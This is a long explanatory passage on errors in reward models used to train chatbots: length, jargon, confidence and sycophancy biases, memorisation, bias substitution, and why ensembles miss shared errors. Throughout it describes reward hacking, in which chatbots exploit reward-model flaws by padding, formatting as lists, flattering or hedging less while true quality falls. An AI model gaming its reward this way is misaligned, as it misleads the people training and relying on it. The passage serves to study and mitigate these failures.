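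Four reward models trained on the same 80,000 comparisons disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so a strong preference isn't always an error. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for the models' choices and −0.12 for people's.

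The human votes are a noisy standard. For length, the published agreement figure implies that all three people chose the same answer in only about one pair in six, so even a perfect reward model would often disagree with the majority. But random voting would pull the rate at which people chose the longer version towards 50%, so it can't explain why that rate was only a third.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one response used a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was labelled the better one 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of just 0.18. Length correlated with the labels about as much as it did with people's judgements of the rewritten pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter version. The models' preference for length therefore doesn't seem to come simply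 from labels that favour long answers. The remaining explanations are the pretrained features, or some other property of the preferred answers that the models associate with length.

Machine labelling is another possible source of errors. Three commercial language models, asked to choose between the pairs, preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who used such models to label comparisons without checking the labels would add a systematic error in favour of flattery.

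### Adding comparisons that penalise a feature

To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the preferred one unchanged. For each feature, they trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these edited pairs. For lists and jargon, they also included 250 ordinary pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

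| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The models' preference for lists was already about as strong as people's, and their preference for sycophancy was somewhat weaker, so reducing either could only move the models further from people. In the added pairs, only the losing response has the feature, which trains a model to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it. Including some pairs in which the better response has the feature would avoid this.

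Training on a thousand new comparisons changed preferences that had remained after training on 80,000, as expected if few of the original comparisons isolated the feature. But this is weak evidence about the cause, because new comparisons can lower the weight on jargon whether the old weight came from wrong labels, correct labels or pretraining.

### The same comparisons in different networks

Training different networks on the same data is one part of the ideal experiment. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this in *UNMASK* with text classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found ten surface patterns that correlated with the labels, such as the presence of a negative word. They then edited each pattern out of the text while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, which has a similar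 design but different pretraining, relied on six, so the models did not always use a pattern that correlated with the labels in the training data.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison of reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. Three Skywork reward models, which share a training procedure but start from different networks, preferred answers that agreed with the user 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. A reward model from the Allen Institute did so 58% of the time. It starts from a Llama network of the same size and generation as the Skywork model that scored 31%, but was trained on different data. Both the starting network and the training comparisons seem to matter, though each model was tested on a slightly different set of questions.

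Length bias has also changed direction. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect ones, averaging 184, and had a language model pad the correct ones to an average of 477 words. An older reward model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded, but several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, chose it less often. This suggests that developers' choice of comparisons can reverse a bias, although the older model also has a different architecture.

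### Shortcuts that fail on unseen comparisons

A bias can be hard to see on the training data because a network can memorise the exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova measured this memorisation directly in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026). They trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of a dataset, with each comparison included in 20 of them. For each comparison, they took the average probability that those 20 models gave to the recorded choice and subtracted the average from the five models trained without it. Self-influence estimates a similar quantity without the retraining.

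The researchers used 57,900 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, and 137,000 from a second dataset, Community. To find out which comparisons the reward models memorised, they described each response by 84 features, including its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request, and added information about the users and language models.

The reward models relied on length more for unseen comparisons than for ones they had trained on. When a short answer had won, they often predicted this only after training on that comparison. The most heavily memorised PRISM comparisons included winning answers of a single word. Similarly, when a refusal had won, the models tended to predict a win for the response that complied unless they had trained on that comparison. Training on correct labels for unusual pairs therefore improved predictions for those pairs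 without correcting the general tendency to favour longer and more compliant responses.

In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation, apart from how strongly the user preferred one answer, was which language models had written the responses. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of language models that people usually liked, and they did badly on unseen comparisons in which one of those language models lost. In Community, the reward models did worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in this group's English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment.

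The models also memorised comparisons in which the user had a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful because subtle cases need memorising more. For PRISM, the training loss used the strength of the preference, which may partly explain the result, but the same pattern appeared for Community, where the loss had no such term. All of these findings are associations, and the study used reward models with 1 billion parameters, although a smaller test with a larger model gave consistent results.

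A reward model that has learned the styles of particular language models should do worse on responses by other models. Hong, Lee and colleagues tested this in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025), using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true preference. They trained on 51,200 comparisons of responses by 17 language models. On new prompts answered by the same 17, the rank correlation with ArmoRM was 0.705 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). When four other language models wrote the responses, the correlation fell to 0.587.

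### Batch sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the size of the feature vectors. The length of the reward head w stays close to 1 during training, so the network widens the score gaps mainly by moving the two feature vectors further apart. The vectors' lengths then vary more, and on unseen responses they can fall outside the range seen in training. To limit this, the team added a penalty to the loss:

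λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)².

The penalty discourages scores that rise or fall together for a whole prompt, which can happen because comparisons leave the constant c(x) undetermined. It is described as acting on unusually large individual scores, but the formula squares the average score, so scores of +20 and −20 cancel out.

Whatever the reason, models trained with the penalty matched ArmoRM best in every test with new prompts and new writers. The team then trained 8-billion-parameter models on the Skywork comparisons and tested them on RM-Bench. In that benchmark, an elaborate style is a helpful cue in the Easy setting and a misleading one in the Hard setting.

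| | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| Strongest penalty | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty reduced the advantage of an elaborate style without making the model more accurate overall. That can still be useful, because a chatbot in training will exploit a preference for style. A chatbot trained with a weaker penalty wrote responses 39% shorter than one trained with no penalty, and its length-adjusted win rate was slightly higher, at 9.0% compared with 8.4%. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Ye et al. (2025) instead make the kernel insensitive to shortcut features, and report higher accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

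### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

A chatbot trained to raise its score uses every feature that the reward model favours. If developers remove one, the chatbot may rely more on the others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name and study this effect in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

Suppose a reward model wrongly favours both length and confidence. In the starting chatbot's responses, both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because expressing doubt takes extra words. The ideal solution of reinforcement learning, described earlier, moves the two averages by Sg/λ, where S is the features' covariance matrix, g lists their weights in the score, and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting chatbot. With λ = 1 and the weight on confidence fixed at 1, the averages change as follows.

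| Weight on length | Change in average length | Change in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| −1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the rise in confidence, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. This happens because the reward for length had favored longer answers, which tended to be less confident. If the correlation between length and confidence were +0.5 instead, removing the reward for length would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1. Whether correcting one bias strengthens another therefore depends on how the features are correlated in the chatbot's own responses.

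Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed test set can't always show whether correcting a reward model helps or harms the chatbot trained with it. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting chatbot. The reward model, correction, test data and true reward are the same, so every possible score on the test data is too. The correction works in one case, works but strengthens a second bias in another, and makes the chatbot worse in the other two, one of which also changes the second bias. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are. A second theorem states that one can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the true reward and all the unwanted features in the responses of chatbots trained before and after the correction. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes, and in practice nobody has the true reward.

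They also measured the effect in a real chatbot with 3 billion parameters, training it four times at each of three strengths of length penalty. From no penalty to the strongest, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both changes. The rise in confidence may not explain the drop in accuracy, because the rise is small and shorter answers may be less accurate for other reasons.

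Current reward models are biased toward confident answers. In Fein and colleagues' tests, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Corrections can also fail on the feature they target. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that adjusts scores for length across a whole dataset. The average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Best-of-n selection chooses among responses to the same prompt, so these stronger preferences would affect its choices.

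Published corrections may often move a bias instead of removing it, but this is an inference. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers and found that none reported enough to rule it out, and that five showed true reward falling in at least one setting. The missing measurements don't mean that the other corrections failed.

By the same reasoning, if annotators wrongly favour both long and confident answers, and a developer corrects only the labels that favour length, a chatbot trained on the corrected data could become more overconfident than one trained on the original labels.

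### What benchmark accuracy misses

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models on human-written prompts that earlier benchmarks had not used. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the benchmark has 1,865 cases, most of which require the model to score one good response above three worse ones. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of these. Fein and colleagues' five reward models, four at or near the top of the leaderboard at the time, averaged 70.1%. If mistakes on the three worse responses were independent, this average would correspond to about 89% accuracy on single pairs.

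Some of the biases described above barely affect benchmark accuracy. Fein and colleagues found the direction in feature space that separates hedged answers from direct ones and removed it from every feature vector. This greatly reduced the penalty for hedging, but average accuracy stayed at 70.1%. Removing a direction for length lowered accuracy only to 69.3%. Ravuru and Srivastava found surface patterns in the RewardBench 2 data that correlate with which response counts as better. They didn't test whether reward models use these patterns, but a model that did could score well without judging quality.

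Pairwise accuracy also gives little weight to rare, large errors, which selection can make common. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that 1% of them, regardless of quality, contain a phrase that raises their scores above all the others. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, and the model ranks half of those correctly by chance, so its accuracy is about 99%. But best-of-n selection picks a response with the phrase whenever at least one candidate contains it, which happens 47% of the time with 64 candidates and 92% of the time with 256.

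Accuracy also ignores the size of score gaps, which reinforcement learning uses. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reward model with the highest score on the original RewardBench produced the weakest chatbot. They recommend testing a corrected reward model by using it for best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting chatbots. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These tests take much more computation than a benchmark and can't detect changes in features that nobody measures.

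## What ensembles of reward models can and cannot detect

Developers can look for errors without training a chatbot by training several reward models and comparing their scores. If the models in this ensemble make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels part of the error, and strong disagreement about a response suggests that its score is unreliable. Neither averaging nor checking for disagreement helps with the part of the error that all the models share. Models that learned from the same wrong labels through similar features will make many of the same mistakes.

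Averaging an ensemble can work very well when its members differ. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied a simulated agent that earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The training data seldom covered the other room, and single reward networks gave some places there very high scores by chance. New agents trained on those scores sometimes earned almost nothing. When the team averaged five networks, each trained on its own resampled data, the false high scores shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as the one that had gathered the data. These networks shared no pretraining, so their false high scores were unlikely to fall in the same places. Language reward models usually start from the same pretrained network, so their errors may overlap more.

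### How much averaging helps

Let eⱼ be the error in member j's estimate of the score gap between two responses. Suppose that each of J members has errors with mean zero and variance σ², and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the summed error has J terms equal to σ² and J(J − 1) covariance terms that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

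Var(mean error) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²)/J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

The average of J independent members would have variance σ²/J, so an ensemble with correlation ρ is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. Five members with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.67, independent members. Adding more members at that correlation can never raise this number above 1/ρ = 2. This is the same survey formula used earlier to calculate that 1,000 raters were equivalent to 48.

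More optimistic results depend on errors averaging out. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that under "mild assumptions", a chatbot trained on the average of n reward models approaches the ideal reward at a rate of 1/√n. If the models' errors are correlated, the typical error of the average score levels off at σ√ρ instead of shrinking to zero, where σ is the typical error of a single model and ρ is the correlation between models' errors.

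Disagreement changes in the opposite direction. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure it as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. When no member has a constant offset from the others, its expected value is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. For five members with σ² = 1, the figures are:

| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Worth in independent members |
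|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.09 |

The variance of the mean error and the disagreement always add up to σ², so an ensemble with a large shared error shows less disagreement and looks more trustworthy than one whose errors cancel. A developer who knew σ² could subtract the disagreement from it to get the variance of the mean error, but finding σ² requires the true scores.

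### What disagreement responds to

If an ensemble's members share fixed features, the same labels and the same penalty, the training loss has a single minimum, so every member ends up with the same reward head, whatever its random seed. Resampling the data is one way to make the members differ. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member, with equal probability.

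In the earlier example of 40 near-even comparisons that differ by one unit of length, flipping one label moved the length weight by 0.1. With this resampling, the flip moves the weight by about 0.2 in half of the members and not at all in the others. The average still moves by 0.1, so the ensemble removes none of the error.

The developer can't see the flipped label in the members' disagreement either. Resampling alone gives the members' weights a standard deviation of 0.32 for length and 0.1 for accuracy, about the same as the chance variation in the earlier example. Flipping one label hardly changes this spread, because when the predicted odds are near even, a right label and a wrong one shift the weights by about the same amount. In this example, disagreement measures how weakly the data determine a feature's weight. This is useful because a wrong label distorts weakly determined weights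 the most, but the developer can't use it to tell whether any label is wrong.

Systematic errors are even harder to notice. In the earlier example, 4,000 comparisons by annotators who favoured longer responses gave length a false weight of 0.41. Ensemble members trained on resampled comparisons would all learn nearly the same weight, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. They would give a response five units longer than another an undeserved lead averaging 2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Subtracting one standard deviation as a precaution would still leave a lead of 1.87.

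### Why scores alone cannot identify a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem has no general solution within the ensemble. They write member j's score for a response as

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

where q is the response's true quality, bⱼ is an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and eⱼ is an error that varies from response to response. Now take any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero, such as how far a response's length is from the average. Replace q with q + h and every eⱼ with eⱼ − h. The two changes cancel, so all the scores stay exactly as they were.

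The members of an ensemble could therefore give the same scores whether longer answers are better or every member overrates them. No calculation on those scores, including a measure of disagreement, can distinguish the two cases. To do that, a developer needs either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about what shared errors look like.

### Best-of-K selection and outside measures of quality

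A shared error matters most when someone selects for high scores. Suppose an ensemble picks the highest-scoring of K responses, and write v for the variance of its mean error. If large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with that variance, Afrin and Shihab show that the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

b̄ + √(2v log K),

where b̄ is the average offset. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most 2√(2v log K). The offset drops out of this second bound because it raises every candidate equally.

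With σ² = 1, K = 64 and no offset, the limit on the overstatement is 2.88 for a single reward model and 1.29 for five independent ones. For five members with ρ = 0.5 it is 2.23, and an unlimited number of such members would lower it only to 2.04. The condition on large errors is important because the variance can be small even if a rare phrase greatly raises every member's score, and selection will favor responses that contain it.

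Using the bound also requires an estimate of v, which people usually get by treating a stronger judge's scores as the truth. Any independent noise in those scores is then counted as error shared by all the members, so noise with variance τ² raises the estimate to v + τ². Afrin and Shihab instead use two outside measures, subtracting each from the ensemble's score and taking the covariance of the two differences. If the measures' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's, the noise cancels and the covariance equals v. In a simulation where v was 0.625, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of that value at every noise level.

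An outside measure that shares the ensemble's bias is worse than a noisy one. If a judge overrates long answers as much as the ensemble does, subtracting the judge's score from the ensemble's cancels the shared error, so the estimate of the ensemble's bias misses it. Another reward model trained on the same labels is therefore a poor outside measure. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing different kinds of measure, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge.

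The method wasn't yet useful on real data. For school mathematics problems, the team used exact answers as one measure and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the median estimated variance was 0.017, so the guarantees were too loose to rule anything out. Tightening them enough would take about 100,000 pairs. For open-ended questions, which have no exact answers to check against, the rankings from two judges had a correlation of −0.21.

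The ensembles gave modest benefits. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate relied on a single outside judge, whose noise may have made it too low. In another test, five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single member, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Using the lowest score, penalising disagreement or weighting the members differently gave no clear improvement over the plain average.

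### Twenty-five reward models trained on the same labels

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough experiment on where the differences between ensemble members come from. The team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Within each size, the five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles faithfully.

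On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on assistant responses, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. A developer choosing by test accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

The reward models diverged once the team used them for selection. Each model picked the best of several summaries, and the other models then scored its choice. The table gives average scores for the largest models on Reddit summaries.

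| Candidates | Scored by the model that chose | Scored by models with the same pretraining | Scored by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model picked the best of 64 candidate summaries, it scored its choice 0.53 higher than models with different pretraining did, but only 0.25 higher than models with the same pretraining did. Models with the same pretraining therefore shared more than half of the overestimate measured by the others, although all 25 models had learned from the same comparisons. Two models picked the same summary 26% of the time if their pretraining differed and 43% of the time if it was the same. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the chatbot's responses also diverged, especially when the penalty for moving the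 chatbot away from its starting point was weak.

The team then built ensembles of five reward models that either shared their pretraining (a "fine-tune ensemble") or were pretrained separately (a "pretrain ensemble"). Because comparisons leave each prompt's constant undetermined, the team added a small penalty to the training loss to keep the two scores in each comparison centred on zero. Without it, the lowest or median score across an ensemble would have been meaningless. The team evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model. For the largest reward models tested, the summary selected from 64 Reddit candidates scored higher than an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with a fine-tune ensemble and 90.0% with a pretrain ensemble. The difference was larger in reinforcement learning, as the average evaluation scores for the 770-million-parameter models on Reddit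 summaries show.

| Reward used in training | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, averaged | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretrain ensemble, averaged | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

When the penalty fell from 0.03 to 0.01, quality declined with the single model and the fine-tune ensemble but still rose with the pretrain ensemble. With the smallest reward models, quality declined even with pretrain ensembles.

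The judge had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Ensembles again beat single models, but PaLM 2's ratings also showed more cases in which further training made responses worse, including some that the first judge had missed.

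### Failures that every member shared

Some failures appeared whichever reward model the team used. Training for helpfulness raised the share of responses written as lists to about half with three of the five ensemble members, and with the ensemble itself. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. Training for faithfulness produced short news summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Varying the pretraining helped little on this task.

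The labels probably didn't cause the lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data were lists, so annotators showed no overall preference for them. For Reddit summaries, the labels slightly favoured texts that were longer and copied more from the source, but reinforcement learning exaggerated this far beyond anything in the data. The experiment doesn't show whether those slight preferences were comparison errors or sound judgements about the summaries annotators saw.

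Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members extrapolate in the same way far from the training data. In the linear example, disagreement between members would not reveal this, because both the disagreement and a longer response's undeserved lead in score grow in proportion to its extra length. The mean minus one standard deviation therefore keeps rising with length, even when responses no longer resemble any that annotators judged.

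### Why two other experiments reached different conclusions

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported much more favourable results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They labelled pairs of responses with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, whose preferences they treated as true. They then trained ensembles of five smaller models on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% of them flipped. The five models started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, differing only in the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the comparisons.

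The team selected the best of up to 12,500 responses. They combined the ensemble's scores in three ways: the plain average, and two more cautious rules that used the lowest score or subtracted a multiple of the variance between members from the average. With either cautious rule, true reward did not fall as selection became stronger, even with 25% of labels wrong. The plain average did not prevent the decline when labels were wrong, though it still beat single models. The ensembles' final performance was about 30% higher than that of single models with clean labels and about 75% higher with wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single model needed a penalty 20 times larger to prevent the decline, which reduced performance.

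Gleave and Irving had found much less benefit a year earlier. They fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained model to judge Reddit summaries and used disagreement among the members to choose which comparisons to label. After 4,096 comparisons, the reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen ones. To test how well disagreement tracked error, they replaced the human labels with the predictions of a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the right probability for every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspected that members fine-tuned from the same network were too similar, and later results from pretrain ensembles supported this.

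Gleave and Irving asked whether disagreement within the ensemble ranks the errors on ordinary pairs, while Coste and colleagues needed disagreement to be high only for the extreme responses that selection picks out. Disagreement can be a weak signal of error on average and still catch many of the worst cases.

The studies also had different kinds of wrong labels. Coste and colleagues assigned theirs without regard to length or style, so the errors didn't teach every member the same false preference. Members disagreed much more from the start with the wrong labels than without them. Perhaps they memorised individual errors to different degrees because they trained on the comparisons in different orders, though the team didn't test this. The human labels that Eisenstein and colleagues used could also contain systematic errors, which push every member in the same direction.

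The 7-billion-parameter model was the standard of truth in that experiment, so if it favoured long answers, favouring them counted as correct, and the ensemble couldn't have failed by sharing the bias. Eisenstein and colleagues add that they trained each chatbot roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues followed quality during a single run. A chatbot that has not finished training may not yet have exploited the errors available to it. Together, the results support using cautious ensembles to protect against errors peculiar to one member, including some caused by random flips, but give little reason to expect protection against systematic errors.

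### Biases inherited from the base model

If models with different pretraining seeds make more varied errors, models from different companies might vary even more. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored a large set of one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists had previously sorted these words by the values they express.

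Reward models built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing instead. Before any training on comparisons, the original Llama and Gemma language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

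To rule out differences in preference data, the team trained its own reward models on Llama and Gemma networks of 2 to 3 billion parameters, using identical comparisons and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first 4,000 steps, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The team then trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The final gap shrank as the data grew, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

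Training on more data did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. Those built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured relationship words even more than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from the Gemma and Llama models after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between publicly available Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserves the base model's language abilities and may also preserve its values.

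How a model ranks "freedom" against "love" as one-word answers may not predict how it scores a full response. But the pattern fits the earlier analysis of rarely compared features. Few comparisons are likely to isolate these values, so the labels only weakly determine how the model scores them, and the starting network has more influence.

### Mixing base models

In an ensemble that mixes Llama and Gemma, the members would disagree about achievement and relationships, which would alert a developer to this inherited bias. Averaging their scores would give a position between the two, but there is no reason to think people's preferences lie there. Adding a Qwen member would move the average towards relationships.

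Mixing base models doesn't remove the effect of wrong labels that all members learn from. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the variance in each member's error comes from the labels, 40% from the base model and 20% from chance in fine-tuning, and that these parts are independent. The variance of the mean error for five members is then 84% of a single member's variance if they share a base model, and 52% if each has a different one.

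| Five members | Variance of the mean error |
|---|---|
| Same base model, same labels | 0.84 |
| Different base models, same labels | 0.52 |
| Different base models, labels with unrelated errors | 0.20 |

Adding more base models could not bring the figure below 0.40 without new labels. Splitting one dataset into five wouldn't produce the result in the last row if the annotators had the same habits throughout. The ensemble members would need labels from people or procedures that make different kinds of errors.

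Agreement between ensemble members with different base models also becomes harder to interpret as preference data grows. Llama and Gemma members trained on few comparisons may disagree because of their pretraining. With more comparisons, both move towards the preferences in the labels, so they disagree less whether the labels are right or systematically wrong.

Even the errors that come from base models may be less varied than the table assumes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 language models and the other 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture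 shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. Choosing the best base models for an ensemble may therefore also mean choosing those with the most similar errors.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option may be especially tempting, and if the official answer is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for the same answer. But the pattern has continued in newer tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

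Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families, mainly on judging how one sentence relates to another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could raise that to at most 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. On preference pairs from RewardBench, which are closer to what reward models judge, the nine were worth 2.0 independent judges. More elaborate ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through correlation, even with access to the right answers.

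These are language models answering questions, so the exact correlations may not hold for reward models trained on a common set of labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a mixed ensemble as a training reward. A language model learned to solve mathematics problems, and its reward was the average log-probability that four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families gave to "Yes" when evaluating its solutions. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but after an initial improvement, the share of correct answers fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so some of the rise may have come from changes in that evaluator rather than from errors that all four shared.
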